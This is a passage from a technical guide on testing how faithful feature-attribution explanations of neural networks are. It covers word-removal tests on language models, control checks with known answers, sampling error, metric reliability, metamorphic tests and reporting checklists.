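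A low deletion area doesn't guarantee that a map is specific to the explained class. In Kavak and Wachinger's comparison, Deconvolution, an older relative of Guided Backpropagation, produced almost identical maps for different classes. But its deletion area was 0.158, apparently better than the 0.264 of Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. The comparison is rough because Deconvolution ran on only one of the two networks. Deconvolution's insertion area was 0.117, much worse than the 0.277 of Integrated Gradients, so it is useful to report both areas.

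Kavak and Wachinger also criticise an earlier method, DiffIG, for guiding its explanations with a model trained to predict DiffIG's own test score. The guidance seems to have had little effect, since DiffIG kept 96 to 99 percent of its best score without it. A high score after optimisation may therefore not be due to the optimisation, and checking this requires a comparison without it.

### Removing words

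A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), each of which is either present or absent, so text can't be perturbed by a small radius. Adding noise to the token embeddings produces vectors that lie between those of real tokens and correspond to no text. Evaluations on text therefore use the share of tokens removed instead of a radius.

Some recent tests remove words at random, keeping each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, which lies between 0 and 1. They replace the embeddings of the removed words with zeros. The soft sufficiency score measures how much of the original prediction remains. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this procedure. It keeps more words for attribution methods with higher average scores, so it effectively tests those methods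 at a smaller radius. The table shows results for film reviews and a Llama model.

| Attribution | Average words kept | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own, simply because they kept so many words.

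Huang and Chan correct this by raising a method's scores to a power α, chosen so their average equals a target share of words kept. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 keep half the words on average. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which lowers the share to 36 percent without changing the order. They repeat the test for target shares from 5 to 95 percent and compare all methods at the same share.

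When the share was controlled, random scores no longer did well on sufficiency. Averaged over five datasets, they got 0.43 and 0.37 on the two language models tested, while the best methods got 0.51 and 0.47. But most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order or the models need more context to do the task.

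Controlling the share of words removed doesn't make the inputs natural. The companion score, soft comprehensiveness, removes high-scoring words and divides the resulting change in the model's predictions by the change from zeroing the whole text. On one model, the average ratio ranged from 1.56 to 2.40 for a set of yes-or-no questions. Removing some words therefore changed the predictions more than zeroing the whole text, which suggests that the model was reacting to the damaged text. Grad-ELLM ranks first on that model, but its average drops to fourth of nine without this dataset.

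Huang and Chan also describe a version that holds the model's attention weights at their values for the original text. The change in output then comes mainly from the content of the missing words, because the attention weights can't change in response to the gaps. This isolates one source of odd behaviour, but it tests an artificially restricted model.

### Users who ask about removal

Despite these problems, large-radius tests are worth keeping, because some people want to know how the output would change if a feature were removed. A moderator may ask whether a filter would still block a post without a particular word, and a doctor may ask whether a classifier would still report cancer without the lesion. The slope at the original input doesn't answer either question, since it can be zero where the output has levelled off, even if removing the feature would change the output.

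Some methods are designed to measure the effect of removing features. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that RISE's score for a pixel is roughly the network's average output over random masks that keep that pixel. A small-radius test can't show whether such scores measure the effect of removal well.

A large perturbation can still produce an input that resembles the training data. Setting an applicant's car loan to zero may be a big change in standardised units, but plenty of applicants have no car loan. Deleting an adjective usually leaves another ordinary sentence, so a tester can run the model on that sentence instead of zeroing the adjective's embedding. For the doctor's question, the right replacement is healthy tissue rather than a black square, so a generator may be worth training on healthy scans.

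Where no natural replacement exists, the tester can at least measure how much of the effect comes from damaging the image by running two controls. Both remove as many pixels as the original test and use the same fill, but one removes scattered random pixels and the other removes random rectangles. If removing a map's top-ranked region lowers the output no more than removing a random rectangle does, the drop is not evidence that the network relied on that region.

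## Running the full test and checking that it works

A complete local test produces a fidelity curve for each attribution method. Faulty code can also produce smooth curves, so the tester needs controls whose correct results are known in advance.

### The procedure

1. Fix the network, the class and the output, and switch off anything random, such as dropout. Choose the perturbation shape to suit the intended use before looking at any scores.
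2. Draw test inputs at random from data held back from training.
3. Set the grid of radii, from just above the rounding floor to the largest change of interest.
4. For each input x, compute f(x) and every method's attribution, and convert the scores to slopes φ.
5. For each input and radius, draw perturbations in opposite pairs, δ and −δ. If clipping is necessary, keep the perturbation that remains after it.
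6. Run the network on each x + δ and subtract f(x) to get the actual change.
7. For each method, compute the predicted change φᵀδ for the same perturbations.
8. For each input and radius, calculate the infidelity, the mean squared actual change, and their ratio, the normalised error.
9. Fit a linear attribution at each radius to a separate set of perturbations, and score it on the perturbations from step 5.
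10. Summarise the errors over the inputs and plot them against the radius, with one line for each method, each control and the fit.

For tabular data, step 5 also needs a check that the altered records are possible. When Burger added Gaussian noise to five features of census records, 73 percent of the altered records broke a physical constraint, mostly because a capital gain or loss became negative. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better. Resampling whole records from the nearest real ones broke no constraints, but it limits the tester to radii at which real records exist.

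With 500 inputs, 12 radii and 200 perturbations at each radius, step 6 takes 1.2 million forward passes, which would take ten minutes on a GPU that processes 2,000 photographs a second. All methods share these runs, so adding a method requires only computing its attributions and doing some multiplication. The gradient needs 500 backward passes, and Integrated Gradients with 50 steps needs 25,000. LIME with 1,000 samples per input needs 500,000 forward passes. Occluding 224 × 224 photographs one pixel at a time would need 25 million, about 21 times as many as the test itself.

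Storing the perturbations for colour photographs of that size would take about 720 gigabytes, so it is easier to compute every method's predicted change while each perturbation is in memory, and to save the random seeds.

### Controls with obvious answers

| Control | Correct result | Likely fault if the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation of zero | No change in output | Dropout still on, or outputs that depend on the rest of the batch |
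| All-zero attribution | Normalised error of exactly 1 at every radius | Mistake in the normalisation |
| Random attribution | Correlation near 0 | Score rewards something other than accurate prediction |
| Linear model | Normalised error of 0 for every converted slope | Wrong units, signs, class or output |
| x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Gaussian noise with σ = 1 | Normalised error of ⅓ for the gradient | Wrong noise size |
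| Attribution computed on a network with random weights | No better than a random attribution | Scores that barely depend on the weights |

The linear model is the most useful control because it exposes several common mistakes. One example is 3x₁ − 2x₂ at the input (2, 0.5), with a baseline of (0, 0) and equal Gaussian noise on both features. Integrated Gradients, occlusion and SHAP with this single baseline all give contributions of (6, −1). Dividing each contribution by the difference between the input and the baseline gives the correct slopes, (3, −2).

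| Mistake | Scores in the test | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, −2) | 0 |
| Contributions not converted to slopes | (6, −1) | 0.77 |
| Absolute values | (3, 2) | 1.23 |
| Perturbation subtracted from the input instead of added | (3, −2) | 4 |

The tester should run this control without the fitted scale factor β, because β would completely hide the last mistake. LIME and sampled SHAP will still have errors slightly above zero because of sampling noise and, for LIME, the penalty in its regression. These errors should shrink with more samples and a smaller penalty. For a linear classifier, the output must be the logit, since the probability is not linear in the input.

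A test on the function x₁x₂ can catch noise of the wrong size, because the normalised error of the function's gradient rises from 0.005 at σ = 0.1 to 0.33 at σ = 1. A test on a linear model would miss this mistake.

Random scores are easy to beat, so harder baselines are worth adding. Shuffling a method's own scores among the features keeps their sizes. Using the method's map for a different photograph also keeps the smoothness and central position that many maps share. If that map performs nearly as well as the real one, the method gives little information about this particular input.

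Yeh and colleagues ran the random-weights control on ResNet-50 by randomising its last layer and comparing the attributions before and after. With signed scores, the rank correlations were between 0.10 and 0.18 for all five methods. With absolute values, they rose to about 0.6 for the gradient, Integrated Gradients and their smoothed versions. Much of a heatmap's apparent stability can therefore come from dropping the signs, which is another reason to test signed scores.

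The all-zero attribution is just as important when methods have different scales. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues compared 17 methods on 20 measures. For images, raw attention maps ranked first on infidelity and KernelSHAP ranked last. This is surprising because infidelity tests predicted changes in output, while an attention map shows how much weight a transformer gives to each patch, which isn't in units of output. Including an all-zero attribution in the ranking would help to show whether attention maps made accurate predictions or just had small scores.

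### The best linear fit as a yardstick

A high normalised error counts against an attribution only if the best linear fit at the same radius has a much lower error. For the function with the kink, Integrated Gradients had a normalised error of 0.250 at r = 0.5, where the best linear fit had an error of 0. At r = 4, its error was 0.342 and the best fit's was 0.325. Better slopes would remove all of the error at r = 0.5 but only 0.017 of the error at r = 4, so Integrated Gradients did worse at r = 0.5 even though its error was lower there.

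The fit in step 9 estimates the best possible error, and fitting on more perturbations improves the estimate. With d features and n independent Gaussian perturbations, the fit's error on new perturbations is, by a standard approximation, (1 + d/(n − d − 1)) times the best possible error. Its error on the perturbations used for fitting is (1 − d/n) times the best possible error.

| Features | Perturbations for fitting | Error on the same perturbations | Error on new perturbations |
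|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 0.90 × best | 1.11 × best |
| 147 | 200 | 0.27 × best | 3.8 × best |
| 147 | 1,000 | 0.85 × best | 1.17 × best |

The figures are rough because the approximation treats curvature that the fit can't capture as random noise. The 147 features could be the 32 × 32 pixel blocks of a photograph in three colour channels, if the tester perturbs each block as a unit. Fitting them with 1,000 perturbations at every input and radius adds 6 million forward passes, five times as many as the main test uses, so the tester may have to use only a subset of inputs. If there are too few perturbations to determine the slopes, Yeh and colleagues suggest adding a small constant to the diagonal of E[δδᵀ] or using a pseudo-inverse.

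Regression on single pixels isn't practical, but the opposite pairs from step 5 give a lower limit on the error at no extra cost. For each pair, calculate

e = ½[f(x + δ) + f(x − δ)] − f(x)

The term e is the sum of the even-order terms in the Taylor expansion. No linear attribution can predict these terms, so infidelity cannot be lower than the mean of e². This limit does not hold if clipping changes one member of a pair more than the other.

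Apart from sampling error, the lowest possible infidelity lies between this lower limit and the error of the fit on new perturbations. If a method's infidelity is already close to the lower limit, little improvement is possible, and the tester can skip the regression.

### Sampling error and fair comparisons

If the prediction errors are roughly normal, an estimate of one input's infidelity from 100 opposite pairs has a standard error of up to 14 percent. The 50 independent draws in *FRInGe* would give about 20 percent. Averaging over 500 inputs reduces the 14 percent error to 0.6 percent, which is usually much less than the uncertainty from the choice of inputs. Extra computing time is therefore better used for more inputs than for more perturbations per input, unless the aim is to judge the explanation of one input.

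For the same reason, 500 inputs with 200 perturbations each are not 100,000 independent observations, so a bootstrap should resample whole inputs, each with all its perturbations. Burger did this for 50 inputs to compare a surrogate's error close to the input with its error over the whole neighbourhood. The difference averaged 0.056, with a 95 percent interval from 0.042 to 0.069.

Comparisons between methods should use the difference in error on each input, since some inputs are hard for every method. Suppose the normalised errors of two methods each have a standard deviation of 0.3 across 500 inputs, and their correlation is 0.9. An average difference of 0.02 is then 3.3 standard errors if the tester pairs the results by input, but only about one if they are treated as independent samples. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning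 Models on Tabular Data*, compared three methods on the same inputs in each of 32 datasets.

Their results also show how outliers can inflate an average. They measured the largest change in each explanation under small changes to the input. For feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its mean, this averaged less than 1 in most groups of models but 12.8 in one group, where the maximum was 72.6. Klein and colleagues found their raw scores so skewed that they took medians and then ranked the methods. Medians handle outliers well, but ranks don't show whether a method lost by 0.001 or by 0.5. It is more informative to plot the median and quartiles at each radius, along with the share of inputs on which the method beats the all-zero attribution.

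Comparing all 15 pairs of the six methods at 12 radii takes 180 comparisons. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about nine would look significant even if all the methods were equally good. A claim that two curves cross needs clear differences in opposite directions over several neighbouring radii, preferably confirmed on new inputs.

All these intervals describe one trained network. A claim about an architecture requires retraining the network with different random seeds and repeating the test on each copy. Testing five networks takes 6 million forward passes and gives five observations, however many inputs each network processes. Repeated splits of one dataset are weaker evidence than they look. Burger found that a surrogate fitted to LIME's own samples had a higher error than one fitted to real records in all ten splits of the census data, but the splits shared many of the same people.

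A repeat that changes only the random seed is also worth running. When Burger drew a second sample from the same pool of records, the top-ranked feature changed in 8 percent of cases. Sampling variation could therefore account for up to half of the changes seen after shuffling, which occurred in 16 to 20 percent of cases.

### How reliable existing scores are

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) carried out the most detailed check of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They ranked the attribution methods separately on each image and measured how well the rankings agreed. Their statistic, Krippendorff's α, is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings agree no more than expected by chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

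They compared four attribution methods using three scores on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and one network with 86 percent accuracy. Two of the scores add up the fall in the network's output as the tester replaces 100 of the 1,024 pixels, one starting from the most relevant pixel and the other from the least. The third is the correlation between a pixel's attribution and the effect of replacing that pixel alone.

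| Score | α, replacing pixels with the average colour | α, replacing pixels with random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant pixels first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant pixels first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The highest agreement between images in the study was α = 0.48, for a set of methods that included an edge detector that ignores the network. The edge detector did poorly on most images when the most relevant pixels were replaced first, and this consistency raised α. But when the least relevant pixels were replaced first, it was among the best methods, because it gives low scores to flat areas of colour, and replacing those areas removes little that the classifier needs.

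For SHAP, the single-pixel score and the most-relevant-first score were also uncorrelated across images (0.00). SHAP's two removal scores had a correlation of 0.77, which is a bad sign because a good map should score high on one and low on the other. Some images probably lose their class quickly whichever pixels change. Dividing by the mean squared actual change, or subtracting the result for a random order on the same image, would reduce this effect.

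A low α can mean that a score is noisy or that different methods are best for different images. The single-pixel score used 100 pixels per image, which gives each correlation a standard error of about 0.1, so noise probably explains part of its low α. To separate the two causes, a tester can split each image's perturbations in half and rank the methods on each half. If the two rankings for an image differ, the test needs more perturbations. If they match but the rankings still differ between images, the best method really does vary by image.

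Tomsett and colleagues present their numbers as an illustration from one network, not as general estimates. Their removal scores also use perturbations far larger than those at the start of a fidelity curve. A local test should therefore report its own α at each radius.

Klein and colleagues looked for agreement on a larger scale, with three image datasets and three architectures. For each attribution method, they tested whether the faithfulness measures ranked it more consistently than random ranking would. Averaged over the methods, the measures did so in only 44 percent of cases. Part of this disagreement is legitimate, for the reasons Shanklin and colleagues give. Each measure's rankings were mostly similar across datasets and architectures, with Grad-CAM and its relatives among the exceptions.

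### Metamorphic tests

Software testers face a similar difficulty when nobody knows a program's correct output. In metamorphic testing, they instead check relations that should hold between outputs. For example, a route planner should find the same distance from A to B as from B to A if every road is two-way.

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) apply this idea to explanations. A Rashomon set is a group of models that are about equally accurate but may work differently. They trained 85 models on each of two tabular datasets and kept those with a squared error within 15 percent of the best, which left 16 models of house prices and 27 of wine quality. They then shifted one feature at a time by a fixed amount and counted how often SHAP and LIME broke five relations.

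| Relation | SHAP, housing | LIME, housing | SHAP, wine | LIME, wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top-scored feature moves the output more than the bottom-scored one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Two models with the same top feature respond to it in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Two models with different top features are each more sensitive to their own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
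| Low-scored features barely affect the output or the explanation | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The top two features move the output in proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The scores ranked the features better than random attributions did. The average rank correlation between scores and actual changes was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on the housing data, and about 0.3 for both on the wine data, compared with roughly 0 for random attributions. The sizes of the scores were much less accurate (last row).

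However, the test itself may cause some of these failures. Spieker and colleagues scaled each attribution so that its largest score was 1, which doesn't turn contributions into slopes. Suppose a linear model has a slope of 1 for each of two features, and an input is 2 units above the average on the first and 0.5 on the second. The SHAP scores are 2 and 0.5, but shifting either feature by the same amount changes the output equally, so SHAP violates the last relation even though its scores are correct. Running the test on a linear model as a control would have revealed this.

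The models they kept were all ensembles of decision trees, whose output changes in steps, so the results probably also depend on the size of the shift. They used one shift size and 50 test inputs per dataset, and acknowledge both as limits. The high failure rates in the third row are based on few cases, since at most 12 percent of model pairs disagreed about the top feature. These rates only weakly support the suggestion that differences between explanations often come from the explanation method instead of the models.

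Metamorphic relations can also check a local test's code on the real network. Adding 10 to every output should leave all the scores unchanged, apart from rounding. Doubling both the output and the attribution should quadruple the infidelity but leave the normalised error unchanged. Expressing income in thousands of dollars should not affect the scores if the tester also converts the perturbations and slopes. These checks work even on a curved network, where the correct error is unknown.

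### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for attribution studies, which they say is not an agreed standard. It covers most of what another researcher needs, but a local test requires more detail on nearly every item.

| Checklist item | Details to add for a local test |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Class, logit or probability, numerical precision |
| Features and display | Signed scores for each channel, before any processing for display |
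| Baseline | Treatment of features that already equal the baseline |
| Perturbation distribution | Shape, radii, norm, units and clipping |
| Path or sampling design | Each method's own settings, such as SmoothGrad's σ |
| Mathematical properties | Whether the scores are slopes or contributions, and the conversion |
| Sampling and uncertainty | Numbers of inputs, perturbations and networks, seeds, intervals over inputs |
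| Sanity checks | Results of all the controls |
| Faithfulness and stability | Exact formula, use of β, mean squared actual change, best linear fit |
| Known weaknesses | Share of impossible inputs, and of perturbations that change the class |

One of their worked examples shows why the extra detail matters. It reports an infidelity of 0.012 for SHAP scores on a credit model, with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1. The model outputs the probability of default, so the change predicted from the scores is typically off by about 11 percentage points. The scores account for 90 percent of the mean squared actual change if that is 0.12, but do no better than all-zero scores if it is 0.012. The example omits this figure, the units of the noise, and whether the SHAP scores were slopes or contributions.

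When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend confirming that both explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their baselines and definitions of a missing feature. The next step is to measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget. The disagreement counts as real only if it remains after these checks. In a local test, the evaluator should also check the conversion to slopes.

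The network's outputs, the original inputs, and the code and seeds that regenerate the perturbations are the most useful things to publish with the curves. With them, another researcher can score a new set of attributions without running the network on the perturbed inputs again. The 1.2 million outputs in the example fit into about 10 megabytes.
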